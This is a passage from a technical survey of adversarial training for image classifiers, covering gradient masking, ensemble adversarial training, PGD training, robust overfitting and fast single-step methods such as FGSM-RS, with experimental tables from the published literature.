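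Pan's experiment is also relevant to whether "minimum" is the right word. Pan moved in a straight line from an average of recent weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights, recomputing the attack along the way. The training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while robustness fell by 69% to 77%. The loss was no lower at the collapsed weights than at the robust average. This agrees with the claim that the one-step objective does not distinguish between the two kinds of solution. It fits less well with the reward-hacking comparison, which suggests that spoiling the attack lowers the training loss. In Pan's account, the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, and nothing brings them back.

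### Attacks computed on other networks

Adversarial examples computed from a network's own gradient should fool it more often than examples computed from another network's. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on ImageNet. They computed one-step least-likely-class examples on several networks and tried each set on all the others, using 10,000 test images and a perturbation budget of 16/256. The table gives the error rates.

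| Network under attack | Its own examples | Examples from ordinary Inception v4 | Examples from one-step-trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Inception v3 | 69.6% | 43.8% | 36.4% |
| Ordinary Inception ResNet v2 | 50.7% | 38.0% | 30.8% |
| One-step-trained Inception v3 | 26.6% | 36.3% | – |
| One-step-trained Inception ResNet v2 | 21.4% | 31.0% | 25.7% |

Adversarial examples made with a network's own gradient were by far the most damaging to ordinary networks but the least damaging to adversarially trained ones. The adversarially trained Inception v3 misclassified 22.0% of clean images. Examples made with its own gradient raised that error rate by less than five percentage points, while examples made with Inception v4 raised it by about fourteen.

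The last column shows how much weaker the trained network's examples had become. Against the ordinary Inception ResNet v2, which had a clean error of 19.6%, examples from the trained Inception v3 produced an error of 30.8%, compared with 38.0% for examples from the ordinary Inception v3.

Adversarial training gave some real protection. The same Inception v4 examples caused 43.8% error on the ordinary Inception v3 and 36.3% on the trained one, an improvement of 7.5 points, although the two networks were equally accurate on clean images. Testing each network only on its own examples would have shown an improvement of 43 points.

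These results also contradict Kurakin and colleagues' conclusion that their network should be safe from attackers without access to it. They based that conclusion on their finding that many-step examples seldom transfer from one network to another, but such attackers can use one-step examples, which transfer better.

On MNIST, Papernot and colleagues had already seen signs of the same problem in networks trained on FGSM examples. With a training budget of 0.15 and an attack budget of 0.3, examples computed from the network's own gradient fooled it 10.1% of the time, and examples computed from a substitute's gradient fooled it 38.5% of the time. When the training budget was also 0.3, these rates fell to 0.9% and 1.3%. Masking can also occur at the larger training budget, although Papernot and colleagues concluded that only training on small changes leads to it. Tramèr and colleagues trained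 several MNIST networks at 0.3, and one of them had an error of 3.7% on its own FGSM examples and 29.3% on examples from a different architecture. They had used the predicted label in the training attack, so label leaking cannot explain the gap.

One of their MNIST architectures, which used input dropout (blanking out random pixels during training), did not follow the pattern. Its own adversarial examples still caused more errors (11.6%) than any transferred ones (8.9% at most). Tramèr and colleagues think the random blanks made the training examples more varied. They found that adding input dropout to the other architectures helped only slightly, and they did not use it on ImageNet because earlier work had found that it reduces accuracy there.

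### Ensemble adversarial training

The model can reach the degenerate solution because the same weights determine both the classification and the attack. One remedy is to train with a stronger attack, but this takes more computation. Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which takes less and uses some adversarial examples from other networks whose weights stay fixed. Adversarial examples often transfer between networks, so these should still be harmful, and changing the weights of the network being trained cannot weaken them.

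1. Train a few ordinary networks in advance and freeze them.
2. For each batch, pick a source at random, either one of the frozen networks or the network in training.
3. Compute one-step examples on that source and replace half of the batch with them.
4. Update the network in training, and continue with the next batch.

The frozen networks' gradients never change, so they can be computed once for the whole training set. With two frozen networks, on average only one batch in three would then need a new attack. But Inception v3 took about 280 passes through the data to converge, compared with 187 for plain one-step training, partly because the batches were smaller.

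Tramèr and colleagues supported the method with a theorem from domain adaptation, the study of models that train on one kind of data and face another. Let R̂ be the average loss on N examples attacked through the frozen networks, and R* the expected loss under some future attack. For networks from a given class and a bounded loss, with probability at least 1 − p,

$$|\hat R - R^{*}| \;\le\; \text{disc} + 2\,\mathcal{R}_N + O\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(1/p)}{N}}\right).$$

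Here 𝓡_N measures how easily networks of this class can fit random noise. Both it and the last term shrink as the amount of data grows, but the discrepancy, disc, does not. The discrepancy measures how much the rate of agreement between two networks can change when the future attack replaces the training attacks, for the worst pair of networks in the class. The theorem therefore gives only a weak guarantee against an attack that differs greatly from those in training. Tramèr and colleagues thought that stronger guarantees could not be obtained on ImageNet and relied on experiments.

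They tested each network on 20 attacks computed on three networks not used in training, and recorded the worst result. The table again shows error rates.

| Network and training | Clean images | Own one-step attack | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, one-step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with two frozen networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
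| Inception v3, ensemble with three frozen networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, one-step | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble with two frozen networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

For Inception ResNet v2, the worst transferred error fell from 34.5% to 27.0%, while error on clean images rose by 0.4 points. A third frozen network made little difference for Inception v3. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the main benefit came from separating the attack from the network being trained, and that variety among the sources mattered less. The MNIST results were more mixed. For one architecture, training with three frozen networks halved the worst transferred error, from 29.3% to 14.5%. For another, training with one frozen network raised it from 32.5% to 38.6%, and training with three lowered it only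 to 29.8%.

Ensemble training also reduced masking. The approximation ratio of Inception v3 rose from 7% to 13% with two frozen networks and 18% with three, close to the 19% of the ordinary network. But a network with an unmasked gradient can still be easy to fool, as ordinary networks are. White-box many-step attacks did about as much damage to the ensemble-trained networks as to the one trained on its own examples alone. Ensemble training improved resistance to transferred examples but did not make the networks robust to an attacker who had their weights.

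### Stronger transfer attacks

The method looked very successful at first. Tramèr and colleagues entered their Inception ResNet v2 in a 2017 competition in which the attackers had no direct access to the defending models. The model placed first of 70 entries in the first round, with an average accuracy of 95.3% on a deliberately easy set of images, compared with 97.9% on the clean versions. They then published the weights, and most of the top entries in the final round built on them. The winner of that round also averaged 95.3%, but scored only 11.8% against some of the attacks.

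*Skip Connections Matter* (2020) presents a stronger transfer attack that exploits skip connections, which carry a signal unchanged around a block of layers. When the attacker computes the gradient on a source network, part of it passes through each block and part goes around. The attack shrinks the part that passes through, which makes the examples less specific to that source and takes no extra computation. The experiments used a single ResNet-152 as the source and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Plain PGD examples fooled the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 on 7.0% of images. The new attack raised this to 20.0%, and combining it with an older attack designed for adversarially trained targets raised it to 44.0%.

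In April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues added a note to their paper reporting that their most robust ImageNet network had 22% accuracy under the strongest attack from this line of work. They judged that ensemble training still helped somewhat against such attacks, but that many-step adversarial training, which others had by then scaled up to ImageNet, had superseded it. Much of the robustness measured in 2017 had appeared because the transfer attacks available then were weak.

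Training on attacks from fixed networks is still used for a narrower purpose. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) use it to defend against attackers who compute adversarial examples on publicly available models. They trained on attacks from three or four public models, chosen mainly for differences in how they had been trained, and tested against 24 public models and 11 attack methods. On ImageNet, their network kept 62% accuracy under the strongest of these attacks, compared with 36% for the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture. Its clean accuracy was 78%, two points below that of an undefended network. These figures assume that the defender keeps the weights secret and blocks repeated queries, and that the attacker cannot train a substitute model.

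## Training on many-step PGD examples

Ensemble adversarial training counters gradient masking by using gradients from other networks. The other remedy is to keep attacking the network itself, but with a more thorough search that doesn't depend on a single, possibly misleading gradient at the original image. Mądry and colleagues made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard attack for this in 2017.

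### The algorithm

PGD needs a budget ε, a step size α and a number of steps. Training on an image x with label y proceeds as follows.

1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to every coordinate of x. This is the starting point x⁰.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point, and move every coordinate by α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Move any coordinate that is now more than ε from its original value back to the nearest allowed value. Do the same for values that no pixel can have, such as 260 on the 0 to 255 scale.
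4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the chosen number of steps is complete.
5. Treat the final point as an ordinary training image with label y, and update the weights to lower the loss on it.

Steps 2 and 3 together are

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big),$$

where Π is the projection, here just the clipping in step 3. The word "descent" is there because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. With a single step of size ε and no random start, the procedure reduces to FGSM.

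For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget ε of 8, on the 0 to 255 scale. For MNIST they used 40 steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.3. In both cases a coordinate can travel further than ε but not across the whole allowed range (14 of 16 units on CIFAR-10, and 0.4 of 0.6 on MNIST). They attacked each image once per pass through the data, since the next pass would use a new random start. Every step needs a forward and backward pass through the network, so training takes several times as long as with FGSM.

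### Why the starting point matters

In the one-dimensional example of gradient masking, the loss is 3.0 at −8, 0.2 at −0.5, 0.4 at 0.5 and 0.1 at 8, and is linear between these points. FGSM moves the pixel to 8, where the loss is lowest. The table shows PGD on the same loss, with the step size and number of steps that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10.

| Step | Position, started at 0 | Loss | Position, started at +5 | Loss |
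|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 5 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.34 | 3 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.34 | −1 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.30 | −3 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.34 | −5 | 1.88 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.30 | −7 | 2.63 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.34 | −8 | 3.00 |

When the attack starts at 0, it steps over the small peak at 0.5 to where the slope is reversed, then steps back, and repeats this until it ends. When it starts at +5, it jumps from 1 to −1, over the stretch with the misleading slope, and then climbs to the true maximum. The seventh step would end at −9, so clipping puts it at −8. Training then updates the weights using the image that the network gets most wrong, which FGSM training never reaches.

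Given enough steps, a uniformly random start leads to −8 about 72% of the time, and the other 28% end in the same back-and-forth. If the attacker runs the attack from five random starts and keeps the worst result, the chance of missing −8 falls to about 0.2%. With steps shorter than 1, the attack could not jump over the misleading stretch, and every start to the right of −0.5 would end near the small peak.

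### 100,000 restarts

Real images have too many coordinates for anyone to draw the whole loss surface, so Mądry and colleagues sampled it by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of five images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets. The final losses for any one image clustered closely, with no extreme outliers. These losses were also much lower on PGD-trained networks than on ordinarily trained ones.

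The attack reached distinct final points, about as far apart as random points in the allowed region would be, and the directions to them were nearly perpendicular. Along a straight line between two of these maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. So there seem to be many separate maxima with about the same loss, and it hardly matters which one an attack finds.

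Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that no attack using only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input will find much higher maxima than PGD. A network that resists PGD would then resist all such "first-order" attacks. They compared this standard of security to the one in cryptography, where a system counts as secure if it withstands every attacker with a realistic amount of computing time.

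The restarts are good evidence that PGD gives consistent results, but weaker evidence that it is a strong attack. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that 100,000 restarts could miss a rare, isolated maximum in a space with so many dimensions. The losses would also cluster tightly if the gradient were misleading from every starting point. The conjecture therefore needs testing with attacks that work differently.

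### Danskin's theorem and where it fails

Even a perfect attack leaves a question about the weight update. Training lowers the loss at the one altered image that the attack found, while the goal is to lower the highest loss over all allowed changes. Mądry and colleagues justified the update with Danskin's theorem. Write g(θ, δ) for the loss on one image with change δ, and φ(θ) for its maximum over δ. If g has a continuous gradient with respect to the weights, then the slope of φ in a direction h is

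$$\varphi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta^*}\; h\cdot\nabla_\theta\, g(\theta, \delta^*),$$

where the maximum runs over every δ* that attains the worst-case loss. If only one change does so, the gradient of φ is just the gradient of the loss at that change, and a small enough step against it lowers the worst-case loss (unless the gradient is zero).

Mądry and colleagues went further and derived a corollary for any maximiser, unique or not. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that the corollary is false. Cevher, one of the co-authors, gives a very small counterexample in the talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. Let the loss be θδ, with a single weight θ and δ between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is then |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ gives a loss of 0, so the attack may return δ = 1, where the gradient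 with respect to θ is 1. Stepping against that gradient makes θ negative and the worst-case loss positive, however small the step. Mądry and colleagues showed that moving along the gradient raises the worst-case loss and inferred that moving the opposite way lowers it, but at a kink like this one both directions raise it.

In the counterexample θ was already at its best value, but a training step can also raise the worst-case loss when it isn't. Suppose two changes to an image give equal losses, and their gradients with respect to two weights are (1, 2) and (1, −2). A downhill step of 0.1 times the first gradient lowers the first loss by 0.5 but raises the second by 0.3, so the worst-case loss rises. The average of the two gradients is (1, 0), and a downhill step of 0.1 times that average lowers both losses by 0.1. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024)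 makes the general point that making a model less sensitive to one adversarial example can leave it more sensitive to others.

Exact ties between loss maxima may be rare, but near-ties are enough to cause problems when weight updates have a fixed size. The results of the 100,000 restarts suggest that near-ties are common, which makes PGD look reliable as an attack but also undermines the theory behind the weight update.

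Latorre and colleagues proposed an update that combines the gradients from several adversarial examples, much like the average above. On CIFAR-10, it raised robustness faster than PGD training early on, and training was more stable. But PGD training did better on networks with batch normalisation and rectified linear units (ReLUs, which set negative values to zero), both of which most image classifiers use. Latorre and colleagues write that current theory cannot explain this.

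The theorem also assumes smooth functions and an exact maximum. Mądry and colleagues argued that the first assumption matters little because training will practically never land exactly on a ReLU's kink. The second is harder to dismiss. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a network with one weight and one ReLU, trained to output 0 for the input 0. The worst allowed input is 1, but the slope of the loss at 0 is zero, so an attack that starts there never moves. The gradient with respect to the weight is also zero there, so training stops without making the network more robust. A random start on the same side of 0 as the worst input would avoid this.

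Mądry and colleagues could argue only that, when the attack finds an inexact maximum, the update lowers the loss at the example it found. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also accepts that the theorem does not strictly apply, but notes that PGD training works in practice, at least against the kind of change used in training. The case for PGD training is therefore mostly experimental.

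### Larger networks

A straight line may separate two sets of points and still cut through the boxes around individual points. A robust classifier has to keep each whole box on the correct side, which takes a more complicated boundary and so a larger network. Mądry and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a standard residual network and a version with layers ten times as wide, using a perturbation budget of 8/255.

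| Network and training | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, clean images | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard, FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Standard, PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide, clean images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide, FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

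After FGSM training, neither the narrow nor the wide network had any resistance to PGD. With PGD training, the wide network was about eight points more accurate than the narrow one on clean images, but only two points more accurate against 20-step PGD. At this scale, the extra capacity mostly reduced the loss of clean accuracy that came with robustness.

Mądry and colleagues also transferred PGD examples between pairs of wide networks that differed only in their random initial weights. The transferred images cut accuracy to 0.0% when both networks had been trained on FGSM examples, but only to 64.2% when both had been trained on PGD examples. Networks trained on FGSM examples evidently share weaknesses even when their initial weights differ.

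On MNIST they began with a small network that had two and four filters in its convolutional layers, then repeatedly doubled its size. The smallest networks could learn to classify clean digits, but under PGD training at ε = 0.3 they predicted the same digit for every image. A network that always gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.3, whatever the attacker does. One that recognises clean digits but gives the correct digit a probability of only 5% on attacked images has a training loss of 3.0. If a small network can do no better than that under attack, it gets a lower loss by ignoring the image.

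Kurakin and colleagues had suspected that their ImageNet networks were too small for many-step training, and these experiments make that more plausible.

### Accuracy then and since

The next table gives the main 2017 results for MNIST at ε = 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The last row comes from Croce and Hein (2020), who introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They tested the networks that Mądry and colleagues had released. The clean accuracy of these networks (98.5% on MNIST and 87.1% on CIFAR-10) differs slightly from the figures in the first row.

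| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD attack in 2017 | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| AutoAttack | 88.5% | 44.0% |

The strongest PGD attack used 100 steps and 20 random starts on MNIST, and 20 steps on CIFAR-10. An ordinary MNIST network of the same design had 99.2% accuracy on clean images and 6.4% under FGSM.

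These two networks lost very little of their apparent robustness under later attacks, whereas many defences from those years lost most of theirs. AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of the released CIFAR-10 network by three points from the previously published 47.0%. The best single gradient-based attack in the set accounted for nearly all of that drop, lowering accuracy to 44.3%. The first-order conjecture was roughly right, though it slightly overstated PGD's strength, partly because PGD's fixed step size is seldom the best one.

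On MNIST, the strength of a PGD attack can depend on its random starting point. In *MNIST challenge*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) invited researchers to attack a PGD-trained network and kept a public ranking. One run of 100-step PGD left the network's accuracy at 92.5%, and 50 random restarts lowered it to 89.6%. If every start led to an equally high loss, restarts would have barely lowered accuracy, so the clustering of losses seen on five images evidently does not hold for every digit. The exceptions matter most for images close to being misclassified. The strongest attack in the ranking, from August 2021, lowered accuracy to 88.0%.

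Croce and Hein found that on MNIST, Square Attack, the gradient-free member of AutoAttack, cut accuracy to 88.6%, while the best gradient-based member cut it only to 90.6%. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack was by far the weakest of the four. This suggests that gradients are less useful for finding adversarial examples on the MNIST network than on the CIFAR-10 one. It does not contradict the conjecture, which covers only attacks that use gradients, and a PGD attack with better-chosen starting points cut accuracy to 88.1% in the challenge.

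CIFAR-10 accuracy has risen a good deal since. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, lists a 2023 network with 92.4% accuracy on clean images and 67.3% under attack at the same perturbation budget.

### Rounding pixels on MNIST

Mądry and colleagues inspected their MNIST network and found that its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter multiplies each pixel by a constant, subtracts another constant and sets negative results to zero. It therefore outputs zero for any pixel below a threshold, so small changes to dark pixels disappear before they reach the rest of the network.

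Rounding every pixel to 0 (black) or 1 (white) has much the same effect. With ε = 0.3, an attacker can raise a pixel from 0.1 to at most 0.4, which still rounds to 0, or lower one from 0.9 to at least 0.6, which still rounds to 1. Only pixels between 0.2 and 0.8 can cross 0.5, and MNIST has few of those. Tramèr and colleagues reported that rounding makes networks similarly robust without adversarial training. They suggested that this shortcut may be why success on MNIST was so hard to repeat on ImageNet.

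Mądry and colleagues had also tried to build the network's techniques in by hand, without adversarial training, and PGD fooled the resulting network on every test image. The two findings are hard to reconcile. One possible explanation for the difference is that a thresholding filter removes changes only to dark pixels, while rounding also removes changes to bright ones.

Thresholds protect against small changes to many pixels, but an attacker might instead make large changes to a few. Two common ways to limit such attacks are to cap the sum of the absolute changes (the ℓ1 norm) or their Euclidean length (the ℓ2 norm). Mądry and colleagues reported that their MNIST network kept quite good accuracy under ℓ2 attacks so large that even people might misread the digits. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, attribute much of this apparent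 robustness to gradient masking. A dark pixel below the threshold has a gradient of zero even if a much larger increase would change the network's answer, so a gradient-based attack can miss that change.

Adding ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks to the training did not fix this. Tramèr and Boneh trained MNIST networks on gradient-based ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. The networks learned to resist ℓ∞ attacks and appeared to resist the other two, but gradient-free attacks cut accuracy to 52%. Training on strong many-step attacks can therefore also produce gradient masking, which researchers had previously associated with weak attacks. The effect seems specific to MNIST and its nearly black-and-white pixels.

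Robustness to one kind of change can also conflict with robustness to another, even without gradient masking. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for a simple two-class problem in which each input has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1 and usually matching the label, and many weak features that each lean slightly towards the label. An attacker can reverse the evidence from all the weak features by shifting every feature a little, or flip the strong one with a change of ℓ1 norm 2. Whichever features a classifier relies on, its average error over the two attacks is at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer. The conflict was milder on real images, where networks trained against several kinds of change usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher on each kind than networks trained against that kind alone.

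### Robust overfitting

In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, the loss fell steadily on training images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and also measured accuracy on attacked test images. That accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first planned cut in the learning rate at epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while accuracy on attacked training images kept rising. They named this robust overfitting. The decline is gradual, unlike the sudden collapse that can occur in single-step training.

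The same thing happened on every dataset they tried, including SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset and budget | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, attacked them regularly during training and kept the weights that classified the attacked images most accurately. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network this gave 53.1% robust accuracy, 0.2 points below the result of choosing the best weights on the test set.

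Early stopping also accounted for much of the progress in adversarial training since 2017. The later variant TRADES had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10, which researchers regarded as a large improvement. Rice and colleagues found that this figure depended on stopping early, and that TRADES fell to 49.4% if training ran to the end. With the same architecture and the same 20-step attack, plain PGD training reached 57.7% when they stopped it at its best point, although they chose that point on the test set, which raises the figure slightly.

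Nothing else they tried worked better on its own than early stopping. Penalizing large weights, blanking out patches of the training images and blending pairs of images all gave lower final robust accuracy. With smoother learning-rate schedules, robust accuracy declined more smoothly, but from a lower peak. Larger networks were more robust throughout training, but their robust accuracy still declined. The only clear improvement came from combining early stopping with 500,000 extra images labelled by an ordinary classifier, which raised robust accuracy to 59.8%.

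Weight averaging is another common remedy. The trainer keeps a second copy of the weights and, after each update, moves it a small fraction of the way towards the current weights. This copy changes slowly, which smooths out the fluctuations of late training, and it is used as the final model. Pan and Yao's PGD baseline combines averaging with early stopping, so it does not show how much averaging contributed.

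### Shared features and the choice of loss

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, offer an explanation of robust overfitting based on the features a network uses to classify images. Some features, such as a frog's eyes, belong to one class. Others, which they call cross-class features, are shared by several classes, as wheels are by cars and trucks.

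To measure this, they used the classifier's last layer, which computes each class's score as a sum of features times weights. For each class, they averaged these products over attacked test images to get a list of how much each feature contributes to the score. They then computed the cosine similarity between the lists for every pair of classes and added up the positive values. A high total means that the network relies on many features shared between classes.

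A CIFAR-10 network trained for 200 epochs reached its peak robust accuracy at epoch 108. The total rose until then and had fallen sharply by the end of training. In one picture of a car, the network at its peak responded to the whole vehicle, including a wheel, while the final network responded only to the roof and misclassified the attacked image.

Their explanation is that shared features help at first, because a wheel rules out the eight classes without wheels. Once the loss is low, however, a wheel in a picture of a car also raises the score for "truck", and since the label is only "car", any probability on "truck" adds to the loss. If the network gives 90% to "car" and 10% to "truck", the loss is 0.1, and the easiest way to lower it further is to stop using wheels. This does no harm on the training images, which the network has partly memorised, but it deprives the network of useful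 evidence on new images under attack.

If this is right, softer labels should help. A label of 90% car and 10% truck would make the network's answer above correct, so training would not push it to stop using the wheel. When Wei and colleagues trained with soft labels from a second, already trained network, they found little difference between the best and final versions in either robustness or shared features. Overfitting and the loss of shared features were also both smaller at smaller budgets. These results fit the hypothesis, but most of the evidence is correlational. The network might drop shared features because it is memorising the training set, in which case the drop would be a symptom of overfitting rather than its cause.

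In a talk, Cevher suggests a different cause, the loss that the attack maximises. Cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error rate (up to a constant factor), so minimising it during training also pushes down errors. But the attack raises this upper bound, which need not cause any errors. The alternative is to run a separate attack for each wrong class, maximising that class's score minus the correct class's score, and train on the most successful result. On CIFAR-10 this means nine attacks per image. Robust overfitting does not occur in the learning curves that Cevher presents.

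The explanation by shared features does not easily account for this. The alternative method still trains with cross-entropy and one-hot labels, which put 100% on one class, so training should still push the network to stop using the wheel. Either the stronger attack keeps the training loss too high for that stage to begin, or one-hot labels are not enough to cause the decline. Measuring shared features during this kind of training would help distinguish these possibilities.

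## Adding a random step before the gradient

PGD starts from a random point, which takes very little time, and then takes many gradient steps, which account for most of the training time. In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues proposed R+FGSM, a much faster attack that also starts with a random step but computes only one gradient. They used the random step to get around masked gradients. R+FGSM was effective as an attack, but training networks on it worked badly. Later versions did train robust networks, after changes to the random step, the gradient step and the clipping.

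### R+FGSM as an attack

R+FGSM divides the budget ε between a random step of size α and a gradient step of size ε − α:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(z), \quad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon-\alpha)\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y)\big).$$

Here z is a list of independent normal random numbers, one per coordinate. The attack uses only their signs, so the random step moves each coordinate up or down by α with equal probability. The two steps together change each coordinate by at most ε, so the attack needs no clipping except to keep pixel values valid. With α = ε/2, the value that Tramèr and colleagues used on ImageNet, the two steps either add up or cancel, so each coordinate changes by −ε, 0 or ε.

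A linear classifier's gradient is perfectly reliable, so the random part of the budget is wasted. In the worked FGSM example, the full gradient step lowered the score by 0.7. R+FGSM with α = ε/2 lowers it by only 0.35 on average, because the random changes cancel out.

The random step helps when the gradient at the image points away from the highest loss, as in the one-dimensional example of gradient masking. The loss there is 3.0 at −8, 0.2 at −0.5, 0.4 at 0.5 and 0.1 at 8, and is linear between these points. If ε = 8 and α = 4, the random step goes to −4 or 4 with equal probability. The slope is negative at both points, so the gradient step goes either from −4 to −8, where the loss is highest, or from 4 to 0, where the loss is 0.3. R+FGSM therefore reaches the maximum half the time, while FGSM always ends at 8, where the loss is 0.1. An attacker who runs R+FGSM five times and keeps the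 result with the highest loss misses the maximum only about 3% of the time.

Tramèr and colleagues tested the random step on 10,000 ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of ε = 16/256, using the version of the attack that pushes the prediction towards the least likely class. They also tried an attack with two gradient steps, each of size ε/2. The table gives the error rates.

| Network | One gradient step | Random step, then one gradient step | Two gradient steps |
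|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Inception v3 | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Ordinary Inception v4 | 60.2% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| Ordinary Inception ResNet v2 | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| One-step-trained Inception v3 | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| One-step-trained Inception ResNet v2 | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The ordinary one-step attack raised the error of the Inception v3 model trained on one-step attacks by less than five percentage points above its error on clean images, but the same attack with a random step first raised it by almost 43 points.

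The attacks in the last two columns differ only in the first half of the budget, which one uses for a random step and the other for a step along the gradient at the original image. Both then compute a gradient at the new point. Starting with the gradient step worked better on four of the five networks, but on the one-step-trained Inception v3 the random step did better by 6.5 points. An uninformative gradient would have done about as well as a random step, so this one must have been leading the attack away from harmful changes. The same thing happens in the one-dimensional example, where two gradient steps of 4 go from 0 to 4 and back to 0, never reaching −8.

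Gradient masking was less severe in the Inception ResNet v2 trained on one-step attacks, since a gradient step was still a stronger attack than a random step. After ensemble adversarial training, two gradient steps were again a stronger attack than a random step followed by one gradient step, which is further evidence that ensemble training reduces masking.

The random step also raised the error of the ordinary networks by 6 to 10 points, even though it used half the budget. Tramèr and colleagues took this as a sign that the loss is generally less smooth very close to an image. On MNIST the step had little effect on undefended networks, whose error changed by between -1.6 and +5.0 points. But four of the five FGSM-trained MNIST networks became much easier to fool, with one network's error rising from 4.3% to 40.6%. The exception was the network with input dropout, which had also shown little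 masking in the transfer tests.

R+FGSM does not find every weakness that gradient masking hides. On another of these MNIST networks, it produced an error of 17.1%, compared with 29.3% for transferred examples. It is mainly a white-box attack, since the random step makes the examples less likely to transfer. An attacker without access to the model could still use it against a service that returns probabilities, by estimating the gradient from many slightly altered queries, but not against one that returns only a label.

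### R+FGSM as a training method

R+FGSM gets around masking, but training on it may not protect a model against PGD. Tramèr and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on R+FGSM examples from MNIST for 100 epochs. It classified more than 90% of R+FGSM examples correctly, but only 18.0% of images attacked with 20-step PGD.

R+FGSM does not remove the cause of masking. The network's weights still determine the gradient at x′, so training can distort the loss there as it can around x.

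### FGSM-RS

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better than Free*, got much better results from a small change to FGSM training. They had noticed that "free" training, a faster alternative to PGD training, produced models that resisted PGD even though each of its attack steps was an FGSM step. Unlike FGSM training, it started each attack from the previous perturbation instead of from zero. They suspected that any non-zero start would help, and tried a uniformly random one. The resulting method, FGSM-RS, works as follows.

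1. Draw a random number between −ε and ε for each coordinate. Together these numbers are the starting perturbation δ.
2. Compute the gradient at x + δ, and move every coordinate of δ by 1.25ε in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Clip every coordinate of δ to the range from −ε to ε.
4. Update the weights on x + δ with the original label.

In the one-dimensional example, the gradient step is now 10. About 56% of starts end exactly at −8. Another 38% end between −8 and −2, on the slope leading up to the maximum, because the long step carries them across the misleading stretch in the middle. Only the 6% that start inside that stretch end at 8. The average loss is 2.4, compared with 1.65 for R+FGSM.

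FGSM-RS differs from R+FGSM in both the start and the gradient step. To separate their effects, Wong and colleagues trained MNIST networks at ε = 0.3 with every combination of start and step, using ten random seeds for each. In this test the full gradient step was ε instead of 1.25ε. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of robust accuracy.

| Random start, per coordinate | Gradient step | Robust accuracy |
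|---|---|---|
| −0.15 or 0.15 (R+FGSM) | 0.15 | 34.6 ± 36.1% |
| −0.15 or 0.15 | 0.30 | 26.5 ± 32.5% |
| Uniform between −0.3 and 0.3 | 0.15 | 72.9 ± 10.4% |
| Uniform between −0.3 and 0.3 | 0.30 | 86.2 ± 0.8% |

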